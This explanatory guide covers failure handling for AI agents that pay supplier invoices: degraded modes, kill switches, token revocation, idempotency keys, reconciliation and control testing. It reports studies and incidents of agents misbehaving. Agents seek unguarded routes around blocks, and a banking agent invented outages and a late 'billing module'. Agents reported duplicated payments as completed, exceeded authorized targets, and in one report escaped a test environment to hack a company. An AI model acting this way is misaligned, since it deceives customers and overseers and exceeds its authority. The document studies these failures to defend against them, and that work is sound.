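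The validator seems to have contributed little, since it accepted only 23 plans and the agents ran 21 of them. Most of the benefit probably came from enforcing the requirements and telling the agent what it could do instead. A company could first try rewriting its refusal messages this way, which is much cheaper than building a validator.

Ma and colleagues also ran 448 scripted cases, a quarter of them payments on a local test ledger. In 112 cases, the authority for an action ended, changed or became impossible to confirm between planning and execution. A version that relied on the original authority allowed all 112 actions, and one that rechecked it before each action refused all 112. No model chose the steps, so these cases test the code, not how an agent would behave with real payments.

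All of these experiments used single agents, and some of the models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may attempt fewer workarounds. OpenAI tested whether its models go beyond their authorized targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI built that test around one past incident, so it is weak evidence of what Astra would do when a payee check times out.

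Several agents could handle a failed control worse than one, because the agent that sees the failure may leave it out of its message to the agent that acts. Nobody seems to have measured this for failed controls, but the MasDrift experiments found that restrictions get lost as work passes down a chain of agents. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), which covers agents that run data centres, proposes that agents freeze at the last state that worked for all of them when they lose contact with their coordinator. Under this rule, the payment agent would start no new payments when it can't reach the planning agent, even if an old message seems to permit one.

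### What to put in a refusal

If the supplier file is unavailable, the gate could return: "Supplier file unavailable. Put order 7731 in the waiting queue and take the next invoice." The agent then has a permitted next step, so it doesn't need to find its own.

Anthropic uses a looser version for its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs. The newsletter article *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* adds that after a block, the software prompts the agent to find a safer approach. After three consecutive blocks, or twenty in total, the software stops and asks a person. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, also explains each block and ends the task once the agent has used its allowed proposals.

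Inviting an agent to try something else is safe only if every alternative passes through the same gate. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent whose action is blocked hasn't necessarily accepted the rule and may look for other tools or unguarded routes. If the company had left a second payment tool connected for testing, an agent would be most likely to use it while the gate was down.

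### Agents that invent an outage

A company also can't rely on its agents to report what has gone wrong. In a test at JPMorgan, a user threatened a banking agent running on GPT-4o with the loss of its connection unless it gave out information. The agent replied three times with what looked like a Python error message, although there had been no error. When the user offered a one-time password instead, the agent carried on as normal.

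Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, then tried to produce this behaviour deliberately. They gave GPT-4o a customer's request that it wasn't allowed to carry out, had a second model play the increasingly frustrated customer, and added instructions that removed the agent's honest options one by one. In 360 turns with those options still available, the agent fabricated nothing. After the researchers removed the billing data and forbade the agent to step out of its role, it told customers that a hand-off to the "billing module", which its prompt never mentioned, was running late. Across two of the stricter settings, six of eight 60-turn sessions contained fabrications, in between 1 and 30 turns each.

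The agent could also persist in a fabrication after receiving correct data. In the same setting, it used the correct balance when the researchers supplied it before any fabrication, but ignored it when they supplied it after three turns of fabrication. Each result comes from a single trial, so the pattern needs to be checked with more trials.

Rodríguez and colleagues call the fabrication spontaneous, which may be too strong. Each step in their series added to the prompt, and earlier steps had given the agent permission to offer plausible explanations and had hinted at this kind of strategy. They also tested only one model, which is now old, in conversations longer than most customers would tolerate. But the conflict is easy to create by accident. The company might tell the planning agent to answer every supplier's question, never to discuss internal problems and never to mention its own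 rules. If the supplier file is down and a supplier asks where its payment is, the agent has no honest answer that satisfies all three instructions.

At the first setting that produced fabrications, only one of the five bank department agents, the one for compliance, fabricated nothing. Its formal manner let it say, truthfully, that it wasn't authorized to comment. This suggests that the planning agent should have a similar sentence, such as "I can't confirm this payment now, and a colleague will reply." Ordinary code, not an agent, should test whether each control is working. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest comparing agents' claims with the system's own records, which could catch an agent reporting a timeout when the logged call succeeded, but they haven't tested the idea.

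### The response to each lost control

Failing closed doesn't have to mean stopping everything. The company can ask which actions depended on the lost control and stop only those.

| Control lost | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Refuse payments at once; let agents read until their five-minute tokens expire | Nobody can confirm that a permission is still valid |
| Policy gate | No payments or edits; agents may keep reading and preparing proposals | Nothing else compares a payment with the company's records |
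| Injection detector | Keep paying known accounts; stop all messages to outsiders | The gate still checks payee and amount, but it can't judge what a message gives away |
| Shared counter | Stop refunds and payments to new accounts | The caps on these actions no longer work |
| Human reviewers | Hold what they would have reviewed; carry on with the rest | Silence isn't approval |
| Log | Stop agents from reading or acting | Nobody could later establish what they had paid or disclosed |

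Payments to known accounts can continue when the injection detector fails. Detectors miss some attacks even when they work, so payments should never depend on them alone. Controls that prevent disclosure should block when they fail, because a disclosure can't be undone. For this reason, *PolicyGuard* (2026), a classifier that stops confidential data from leaving in coding agents' prompts, blocks on any timeout, error or unclear answer, and a false alarm only inconveniences the developer.

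If no reviewer answers a request before the deadline, the system should refuse it. Approving unanswered requests automatically after, say, an hour is dangerous because an attacker could submit one on a Friday evening, when reviewers are unlikely to be working.

Many systems write their logs in the background so that they don't have to stop work when the log is down. Oathpost, the system Shaw tested, instead saves each decision to its database before it answers, and returns an error if it can't. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off parts of the system in 13 ways and compared 155,946 requests with the log. The log contained every decision that a client had received. Shaw then let the database confirm each entry before it had reached the disk, and crashed it in five runs. Each run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, for a total of seven. The log still passed its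 check for tampering, because a chain of records remains valid after losing its newest entries.

This slowed the system down, and one customer's log could handle only about 58 decisions a second on the laptop Shaw used. The invoice system makes one payment every seven seconds, so even 20 logged decisions per invoice would come to only about three a second. The limit would be a much bigger problem for a firm trading at high speed. The log also records decisions, not completed actions. In 287 requests, it recorded a decision but the client never got an answer, so an auditor has to check the bank's records too to confirm whether a payment went out.

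### Five modes for the invoice system

Refusing individual actions isn't enough in a long outage. At 500 invoices an hour, the agents would keep proposing payments, getting refusals and looking for alternatives. The system can instead switch to a degraded mode, a predefined state in which it keeps running with fewer permissions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, says such a mode needs an explicit boundary on what the system can do, and shouldn't just be normal operation that works less well.

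The invoice system could have these five:

| Mode | What agents may do | Triggers | Who may restore the mode above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Everything their permissions allow | | |
| Known payees only | Pay up to £50,000 to accounts the company has paid before; no refunds or outside messages | Loss of the counter, detector or reviewers; an anomaly alert | Ordinary code after a technical fault; the payments manager after an alert |
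| Read-only | Read invoices, check them and save proposals | Loss of the gate or the bank's interface; a second alert within an hour | The engineer on duty and the payments manager |
| Queue for people | Nothing; ordinary code passes unopened invoices to staff | Loss of the identity service or log; signs that someone has manipulated an agent | The payments manager and a security officer |
| Halted | Nothing; the platform stops every agent | A confirmed unauthorized payment; a tampered log | Two senior managers, after an investigation |

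The order follows how much harm an agent could do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, describes the same levels, starting with the least harmful. An agent that only reads and advises mostly wastes time when it fails, whereas one that makes changes can do damage that is hard to reverse.

The "known payees only" mode is the most useful degraded mode because it stops so few payments. In the review figures used earlier, 50 payments a day go to new or changed accounts and 70 exceed £50,000. The other 3,880, or 97%, could continue.

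Queuing invoices for people takes much more staff time. Handling all 4,000 by hand takes 133 hours, so staff have to choose which to pay first. If 5% are urgent, perhaps because the supplier would otherwise stop delivering, that makes 200 invoices and just under seven hours' work. Staff need to pay these through the company's normal manual process, with two people for each payment. An attacker who forces the system into this mode may be hoping that tired clerks will be easier to fool than the gate.

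Each mode's permissions should be a subset of those in the mode above, so that nobody can gain permissions by causing a failure. If two controls fail at once, the stricter mode applies. The gate and the authorization server should read the current mode from a setting that no agent can change, and refuse to act if they can't read it. Payments already on their way to the bank need separate treatment, especially in a full halt.

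### Switching down quickly and up slowly

*JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes a switching rule from a working system in which agents operate a solar telescope at a remote station. After three failed calls in a row to the language model, the system switches to simple data summaries. One successful call restores full operation. This rule is reasonable for a telescope, particularly one where every command goes through separate safety checks in every mode.

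For payments, restoring after one success could do harm. Suppose a damaged counter database answers every fourth test, and the system tests it every ten seconds. The telescope's rule would change the mode twice every 40 seconds. Each return to normal would release a few waiting refunds, possibly with a wrong total. A more cautious set of rules would be:

- Refuse any single action at once if a control it needs doesn't answer.
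- Move to the stricter mode after three failed tests in a row, which takes 30 seconds.
- Move back up only after 30 minutes without a failed test, and only one mode at a time.
- After the second failure in a day, require a person to restore the mode.
- Check every waiting payment again before sending it, and release the backlog gradually.

At the normal rate of 500 payments an hour, a two-hour outage leaves 1,000 waiting. If the gate then sends an extra 250 an hour, clearing the backlog takes four hours. Sending them all at once would be faster, but a sudden burst of payments looks like fraud and could set off the alarms that put the system back into a degraded mode.

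*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that work should resume only after somebody has resolved the problem and renewed the system's authority. In the invoice system, this means issuing new tokens instead of reviving old ones, because the manager may have cancelled the order or put the supplier on hold during the outage. The scripted cases in Ma and colleagues' tests show what can happen when software relies on an earlier permission.

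### Anomaly alerts as a trigger

Some failures don't produce an error. After a faulty update, a gate may promptly approve every request. Anomaly monitoring can catch such failures by comparing the system's behaviour with its usual pattern. For the invoice system, useful measures include gate refusals, the share of money going to recently changed accounts, refunds per hour, and tool calls per invoice. A sudden fall can matter as much as a rise. If the gate normally refuses dozens of requests a day and has refused none since its last update, the gate is probably faulty.

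The threshold determines how many false alarms the company gets. Suppose the gate refuses the same order twice about 50 times in an eight-hour day, or 6.25 times an hour. If these refusals arrive independently, a threshold of 15 an hour would be reached by chance in about 0.2% of hours, or about once in 60 working days. With 20 such measures, the company would get a false alarm about every three days. The real number would be higher because refusals cluster. For example, when a large supplier raises its prices, all its invoices stop matching their orders on the same morning.

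Monitors also miss many violations. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tested runtime controls for robots, and its monitors missed 38.7% of violations and detected a person close to the robot only 24.8% of the time. These figures depend on how sensitive the monitors are, and more sensitive monitors would interrupt more legitimate work.

A single alert should therefore do no more than restrict the system to known payees, which delays about 3% of payments while somebody investigates. A second alert within the hour should stop payments. The system should never return to an earlier mode or skip a check by the gate just because there have been no alerts, since a slow fraud may not look unusual.

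### When stopping does harm

Delaying a supplier's payment by an hour usually does little harm, but some financial agents do work that can't wait. *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, whose controls fail closed by default, acknowledges that this default can itself cause failures in time-critical operations.

Failing closed can be unsafe when an agent's job is to block fraud. Suppose a bank's agent blocks suspicious card payments, and each block has to pass a policy gate. If the gate goes down and fails closed, it refuses all the agent's actions. No blocks take effect, so the bank fails open and lets every fraudulent payment through. The bank has to decide which outcome is safe for its customers, then choose the failure behavior of each component to match.

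When a fraud check fails, approving every payment and declining every payment both cause harm. If a bank handles 10,000 card payments an hour, of which 10 are fraudulent and worth £200 each on average, approving everything would cost about £2,000 an hour. Declining everything would leave 9,990 customers unable to pay for things like groceries or petrol. A simple rule in ordinary code could instead approve payments under £100 at shops the customer has used before and decline the rest. If it approved 90% of the genuine payments and two of the fraudulent ones, the bank would lose less than £200 an hour and turn away about 1,000 customers. These numbers are invented, but a bank could calculate its own by testing several such rules on last year's payments.

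An open market position is harder to handle, because the firm can lose money even if the system does nothing. Suppose a trading agent has bought 30,000 shares at $20 when its gate fails. Blocking all its orders leaves the firm with $600,000 of shares that nobody is managing, and a 5% fall would cost $30,000.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that a guardrail needs a fallback action as well as the ability to refuse. They trained a small model to predict whether an agent's next action would still leave a safe way out, and to take over if it wouldn't. In simulated driving, a guardrail that could only stop the agent had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. The guardrail with a fallback helped the agents reach their destination more often, while the stop-only guardrail did not.

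Their evidence on financial tasks is much thinner. In a simulated shop, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. The trained guardrail succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the model it started from succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training. The driving result probably matters more for trading, because it shows that a fallback has to begin while there is still room to act. A firm that waits until its broker demands more collateral may have to sell at whatever price it can get.

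Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, propose a compromise for robots that suits trading well. If the gate fails, the system refuses ordinary actions but keeps a small set of emergency actions that people authorized in advance. It never carries out the model's own proposal just because the gate has crashed. For the trading agent, the set could contain two actions: cancelling unfilled orders and reducing the position. If the firm holds x shares and an order would change that by q, ordinary code can confirm that the order only reduces the position by checking that

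|x + q| < |x| and x(x + q) ≥ 0

The first condition requires the position to get smaller, and the second requires that it not flip from owning shares to owing them. Selling 1,000 of the 30,000 shares meets both conditions. Selling 40,000 meets the first but not the second, because the firm would end up owing 10,000 shares.

The emergency orders also need a speed limit and a minimum price. Without a speed limit, forced sales can push the price down and set off more sales, as the stop-losses did in Wang and Saxena's simulation. Selling 1,000 shares every two minutes would close the position in an hour and put less pressure on the price. A minimum price prevents a sale at an absurd price during a brief crash. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guard for agents that use tools, refuses market orders without a price because it can't determine what they would do. If the price falls below the minimum, the code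 stops selling and a trader has to decide what to do. The firm therefore needs someone on call who can reach the broker by phone.

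## Stopping the system and restoring it

A full halt, the strictest of the five modes, depends on a stop control, often called a kill switch, that halts agents without the model's cooperation. Suppose, however, that the bank's list of payments includes one of £18,400 that the gate never approved. Someone has probably copied the bank credential, and closing all four agents would not stop the thief, because the credential works without the agents.

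### What a stop has to reach

An agent's work can continue after its program has closed, even when nobody has stolen anything. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has left a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside provider. The controller receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the token that started the task, and detects that the program has exited. A worker on another machine can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real transaction.

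Work could survive in several places in the invoice system:

| What may still act | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Running agents | The planning agent, or a script in its sandbox | The platform freezes the program |
| Sub-agents | Extra copies of the records agent, started on a busy morning | The platform freezes everything the agents started |
| Queued jobs | A retry set for ten minutes' time | The queue and the scheduler release nothing |
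| Live sessions | An open connection to the supplier file | The database closes it |
| Credentials | Tokens, including those passed to sub-agents | Every system that accepts them starts refusing them |
| Outside providers | A payment that the bank is holding until its due date | The provider cancels it and confirms |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that stopping an agent may mean acting on each of its sub-agents, and proposes that revoking an agent's authority should cancel every credential derived from it. Ordinary token revocation doesn't guarantee this. Zhu and Wang point out that it invalidates one named token, which may already have been used to obtain another token or authorize a job that never rechecks the original.

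The remedy for late actions is a barrier at the system that would carry them out, such as the policy gate. Zhu and Wang tested this with scripted cases in which a late action was already scheduled. The action went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authority at its source. In both runs that added a barrier at the receiving end, the receiving system refused the action.

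It is also hard to tell when a stop is complete. The planning agent's outgoing queue may be empty just before it sends a proposal, and the payment agent's incoming queue may be empty just before the proposal arrives, so checking each queue separately could miss the proposal. Zhu and Wang instead match every message sent against a receipt and report one of three results: stopped, not stopped or unknown. A provider that doesn't answer counts as unknown, however long the company waits.

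### Why the stop can't depend on a model

The simplest stop control would be a message telling the agents to stop, but the model would receive it as more text alongside whatever caused the trouble, and wouldn't process it until its current call had finished. The standard cancellation commands are not much better. MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to one another, both treat cancellation as a request that the receiving program tries to carry out. An agent's report that it has stopped is weak evidence, as the JPMorgan agent that invented an outage showed.

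Ordinary code should carry out the stop. Any one person on duty should be able to trigger it, because a mistaken stop only causes a delay. Restarting takes two senior managers, because a mistaken restart could cost money.

### From the alarm to the last credential

For the unapproved payment of £18,400, the sequence might run as follows. The times are illustrative.

| Time after the alarm | Step | What can still act |
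|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Ordinary code finds the payment, sets the mode to "halted" and calls the engineer on duty | Everything |
| 2 seconds | The gate refuses all new payments and edits | Copies of the bank credential; agents that read data |
| 5 seconds | The authorization server stops issuing tokens and ends the manager's session | About 170 live tokens |
| 10 seconds | The gateway blocks calls to the model, and the platform freezes the agents and everything they started | Queued jobs; live tokens |
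| 20 seconds | The queue and the scheduler stop releasing jobs | Jobs already with outside providers; live tokens |
| 30 seconds | The databases refuse the revoked tokens and close open sessions | Outside providers; copies of the bank credential |
| 1 minute | The engineer phones the bank, while a colleague cancels the keys for other outside tools | Copies of the bank credential |
| 9 minutes | The bank confirms that it has cancelled the credential and lists every order it has received or is holding | Payments already made |

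About 170 tokens are valid at any moment, because the system issues 16,000 a day, or 33 a minute, and each lasts five minutes. If the company froze the agents but did not revoke the tokens, anyone who had copied them could keep reading supplier records until they expired.

A thief could do the most damage with the bank credential, which also takes the longest to cancel. The gate's limits don't apply to a thief who bypasses the gate, and the bank's own limit has to allow the company's normal £8 million a day. The company should arrange in advance for the bank to accept the credential only from the gate's network address and, if the bank offers this, for ordinary code to suspend the credential through the bank's interface. If code can't suspend it, the engineer's first job should be to phone the bank.

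OpenAI's *Control Room*, a page on the system that tracks and stops its research workloads, gives a halt time for that different setting: at most 35 seconds from the decision to intervene until the model's output stops. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 10 November, explains the mechanism. A monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop, and the next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model refuses. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay, which comes from a cache of earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request that depends on it.

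The 35 seconds is a useful benchmark for the steps a company controls itself, but OpenAI runs both the models and the machines they work on. The figure also excludes the time it takes to notice a problem and any action already under way. A payment order that reached the bank a second before the halt would still go through.

### Token lifetime and revocation speed

A stolen token stays useful until it expires or until the system that accepts it learns of the revocation. If ℓ is the time left on the token and v is the time revocation takes to arrive, the thief has

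min(ℓ, v)

If tokens last five minutes and revocation takes 30 seconds, a token remains usable for at most 30 seconds after revocation starts. If revocation took ten minutes, the tokens would expire first and revoking them would achieve nothing. The bank credential might last a year, so limiting its misuse depends on how quickly it can be revoked.

Thirty-second tokens would give the same protection even if the revocation message never arrived. But an invoice that takes the full ten minutes allowed would need 20 tokens for each permission instead of two, and a 30-second outage of the authorization server would stop all work. Checking only a token's signature and expiry time is fast, but a database that does this can accept a revoked token until it receives an updated revocation list. That delay is tolerable for reading one supplier's record, but the gate should check with the authorization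 server before every payment.

Delays grow when a revocation message has to travel down a chain of agents. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a bank with ten agents and three levels of delegation, in which an attacker takes over a payment agent. Agents acted in half of all time steps, a message took ten steps to arrive, and a token lasted 120 steps. An agent would therefore act about five times while a message was in transit and about 60 times over a token's life. Actions did get through while the revocation spread. The simulation also included credentials that expire after a set number of uses. These suit payments well because a single-use token allows only one payment, however slowly the revocation travels.

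*Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers restricting agents further down the chain before ordinary revocation takes effect, or independently of it. The gate does this for payments by refusing them after two seconds.

Stopping only part of the system is harder. Suppose the company's treasury team also uses the records agent. Shutting the agent down would interrupt treasury's work, while leaving it running could let a suspect payment job finish under treasury's authority. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking the link through which authority passed, so that an agent with another valid source of authority keeps working. If the company revokes two links at once, it has to calculate their combined effect, because an agent that draws authority from both the payments manager and treasury can keep working after losing either link but should stop after losing both. During a confirmed theft, stopping everything is probably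 simpler and safer.

### Payments caught in the middle

If the system sends one payment every seven seconds and the bank takes 20 seconds to answer, about three payments would be in progress when the system is stopped. The company needs to find out what happened to each payment before anyone retries it.

The difficult case is a payment that the gate has sent but the bank hasn't confirmed. The request may be lost or still in transit, or the bank may have paid and its reply been lost. All three look like a timeout. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured what agents do next, in 25,930 runs with nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing. At the end of each run, Li checked which actions had taken effect.

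When the action had gone through but the reply was lost, the strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had gone through before retrying. Weaker models repeated it in 18%. But when the request was still in transit, the strongest models checked, found nothing, and created a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered the request twice, the duplicate rate was 74%.

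A better model can't fix this by checking more carefully, because a slow request looks the same to the agent as a lost one until it arrives. The agent has to resend a lost request to finish the job, so it resends slow ones too. Waiting helps only if the delay has a known limit. In one of Li's settings, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and about 13% would exceed an hour.

An idempotency key lets the receiving service prevent duplicate actions. The key is a reference sent with the request, and the service carries out a request with a given key at most once. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the original result. When every service in Li's test accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, an agent had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it on the retry. When ordinary code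 was added to attach the keys, every required action happened exactly once in 99% of runs.

The gate should therefore create the key, using facts that don't change. The key for the first payment on order 7731 could be "7731-1", and the key for a second delivery on the same order would be "7731-2". The network software shouldn't retry by itself unless it reuses the key. In Li's test, automatic retries that the agent couldn't see cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%. The company also has to check that its bank honours keys and find out for how long.

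Letting the agent make up the reference is dangerous, especially after a crash. Many agent frameworks save copies of an agent's state, called checkpoints, and resume from the latest one. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that pays, crashes, and resumes from a checkpoint made before the payment. The model then writes a new reference, so the bank treats the repeated request as a new transaction. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't prevent this, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output. A maintainer of LangGraph, a widely used framework, has confirmed that actions can be repeated and called the problem difficult to fix.

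The same thing can happen to the company's own records. If engineers restore the gate's database from an hour-old backup, about 500 paid orders look unpaid again. At an average of £2,000, paying them again would cost £1 million.

### Reconciling with the bank

Reconciliation means comparing the company's records with the bank's, payment by payment. It does not use the agents' accounts of what happened, because in 90% of the runs where Li's agents had duplicated an action, they reported the task as completed.

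| Gate's record | Bank's record | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sent, no reply | Paid once | Mark it as paid |
| Sent, no reply | No trace | Keep the money reserved and ask the bank; resend with the same key once the bank confirms that it didn't pay |
| Prepared, never sent | No trace | Run all the gate's checks again, then send |
| Sent once | Paid twice | Ask the supplier to return or credit one payment |
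| No record | Paid | Treat it as theft and ask the bank to recall it |

A "no trace" result is safe to act on only if the bank can confirm that the order will not execute later, because a payment missing from the statement could be delayed.

A halt can also interrupt a payment partway through. For example, the company might fund large invoices by moving money from a reserve account into its trading account and then paying the supplier. If the halt comes between the two steps, the money is left in the trading account. Staff can either complete the payment or run a compensating transaction, a new transaction that offsets the earlier one, in this case by moving the money back. Compensation can't always reverse the full effect of a payment. A supplier who credits a duplicate payment a month later has had an interest-free loan, and a thief won't return anything. Compensating transactions should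 pass through the gate with their own keys, or a retry could send the money back twice.

### Knight Capital

In 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in a case involving fast, non-AI software that nobody had a procedure for stopping. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the case, which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

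Knight was updating the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, so when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without checking whether it had already filled the customers' orders. It bought and sold more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders.

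Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in one account, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to any system that could block an order.

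Knight had no procedure for halting the program and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Its technology staff looked for the fault while orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so the same switch turned on Power Peg there too. The order doesn't give the share of the loss caused by this repair. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so if it had built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

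Restoring the previous version spread the fault here, though it is a natural reaction to a bad update. The invoice company should stop payments before anyone looks for the cause, and test old code before restoring it, as it would any other change. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

### How prepared banks say they are

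Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April and asked in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared. Of the respondents, 37.83% chose regulatory reporting for AI failures, the most common answer, and 34.35% chose model kill-switch protocols. The other options were customer remediation and preparedness for adversarial attacks.

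The two leading answers total 72%, and the results have been misread. American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, presents the total as the share of banks without these controls. In a May press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) said the 34% had reported that the protocols "aren't in place". The question didn't ask whether banks had these controls. A bank could have a well-tested stop control and still be weaker there than in the other three areas, or have none and be worse at something else. The respondents were also individuals, not banks. The survey suggests that many bankers worry about stopping and reporting AI failures, but it doesn't show how many banks have a stop control.

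Banks also need a plan for using a stop control. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that the plan should be rehearsed and should cover who has the authority to stop a system, what triggers the stop, what the fallback is, and who notifies the regulator and the customer. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warned in the same article that taking AI offline in the middle of payments without a fallback is itself an operational incident.

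### What the log has to record

Knight's staff couldn't trace their position because one account mixed trades from several sources. A log of four agents working on many invoices at once has the same weakness if it lists only times and actions. Each entry also needs to identify the event that caused the action.

| What to record | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for the invoice run, the event and the event that caused it | Run 88, event 9, caused by event 8 | Linking the steps across agents |
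| The agent, the person it acts for and the token's number | Payment agent, payments manager, token 3307 | Following delegated authority |
| Versions of the model, prompt, tools and gate rules | Gate rules of 3 November | Checking whether a recent change is to blame |
| Everything the model received and returned | A reference to the stored text | Seeing what influenced a decision |
| The request, the gate's decision and the result | £18,400 to the account on file; allowed; sent | Separating attempts from effects |
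| The idempotency key and the bank's reference | 7731-1 and the bank's number | Matching the bank's records |
| Messages sent and received | Proposal sent by the planning agent, accepted by the payment agent | Finding work that is lost or still waiting |

With these fields, an investigator can trace a bad payment from its bank reference back to the PDF that caused it. Searching for that PDF then shows everything else it influenced. The stored text matters because rerunning the model may give a different answer, as *ACRFence* explains.

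The code around the agents should write the log. The log should include the ID numbers of access tokens but never a token itself, because anyone with a leaked log could use the tokens to gain access. The full text contains account numbers and sometimes details of unannounced company takeovers, so it should be kept in a separate encrypted store that only investigators can open.

### The order of restoration

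After a halt, suppliers will complain and somebody will want to restart quickly. The steps below are in this order because each one protects the next.

1. **Preserve the logs.** The platform keeps the agents frozen while engineers copy their contexts, messages, queues and shared notes to storage that no agent can change. They also suspend the rule that deletes notes when a case closes. Afterwards they delete the frozen agents. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, a program for running agents, *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that deleting an agent's sandbox cuts off its supervisor, so the agent can't resume.
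2. **Find the cause.** The investigators identify the earliest bad event, which may be days before the alarm. If a forged invoice arrived on Monday and the alarm came on Thursday, a backup from Wednesday contains the forgery's effects.
3. **Clean the shared memory.** A fresh agent that reads a poisoned note can repeat the original mistake. Engineers delete every note that draws on the forged invoice and rebuild what they need from the company's own records. If they can't tell which notes it influenced, they should discard all the notes written since Monday.
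4. **Issue new credentials.** This comes after the cleaning, because otherwise a contaminated agent could receive them. The agents, the gate and the outside tools all get new ones, and the old ones stay revoked. OpenShell does this whenever it restarts a sandbox.
5. **Restart read-only.** The agents process live invoices and save proposals, which staff compare with their own decisions for a day. Staff also check that the data are live. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk went on using test data after a weekend disaster-recovery exercise.
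6. **Widen in steps.** Once reconciliation is complete, the company might allow 50 payments to known suppliers, with a person checking each one. If those are correct, it moves to the "known payees only" mode for a day or two, and then to normal.

A one-day halt leaves 4,000 invoices waiting. At an extra 250 an hour, the system needs 16 working hours, or two days, to catch up. Staff will have paid the most urgent invoices by hand during the halt. They need to enter each of those payments in the gate's records before the agents start paying again, or the records will still show the money as owed and the gate will let the agents pay it a second time.

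## Testing the controls and showing supervisors that they work

The company needs evidence that its controls work before the agents start paying suppliers, and again after every long halt. Running a few hundred old invoices through a copy of the system and counting how many it pays correctly gives little evidence of this, because it mostly measures how good the agents are at paying invoices.

Suppose the company runs 300 genuine invoices, and the supplier file is down for 20 of them. The system fails open and pays all 300 to the right accounts. Its task success is 100%, but it made 20 payments without checking the payee and would also have paid those 20 invoices if they had been forged. In Ma and colleagues' fault-injection tests, the agents also usually finished the task after dropping a protection.

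In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board noted that judging an agent means asking whether its actions were appropriate, as well as whether it reached its goal. JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, which the bank sent to the Board in July, similarly recommends testing the important intermediate steps. Four measures do this for the invoice system:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
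| Unprotected actions | Payments, edits and outside messages that took effect without a required check |
| Data reaching the wrong agent | Planted account numbers that turn up in the context of an agent with no right to see them |
| Time to stop | Seconds from the alarm to the last action that took effect |
| Legitimate work blocked | Share of valid payments that the system refused or held |

The company needs to count blocked work because a system that refuses everything would never make an unprotected payment.

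All four counts should come from the test bank's ledger, the databases and the stored text that each agent received. Some financial authorities are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, calls this "AI as a judge", according to The Asian Banker. Such a system could help sort thousands of transcripts, but the ledger is better evidence of whether a payment went out.

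### Five tests in order

The tests should run on a copy of the system with fictitious suppliers, a test connection to the bank, and no route to the live network. Reuters reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so the isolation should be checked before the other tests begin.

Tests of ordinary code, which take little effort, come before tests that involve a model. If the gate's payee check has a bug, testers learn little about the agents from a successful attack on them. The numbers below are illustrative.

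| Test | What the testers do | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests of the gate | Send valid and invalid payment requests straight to the gate | The gate decides every request correctly |
| Access attempts | Use each agent's credentials to try what that agent may not do | The receiving system refuses and logs every attempt; no planted data reaches the wrong agent |
| Injected faults | Break each control in several ways while the agents process invoices | No unprotected actions; the correct mode within 30 seconds; at least 99% of the valid work allowed in that mode goes through |
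| Timed stop | Trigger a full halt at a busy moment, without warning the staff | No payment leaves the gate after 2 seconds; no token works after 30 seconds; the bank confirms cancellation within 10 minutes; staff can account for every payment |
| Informed attack | Give skilled testers the code, the prompts, the data map and two weeks | No supplier payment or confidential record reaches the testers; fraudulent refunds stay within the £100,000 cap |

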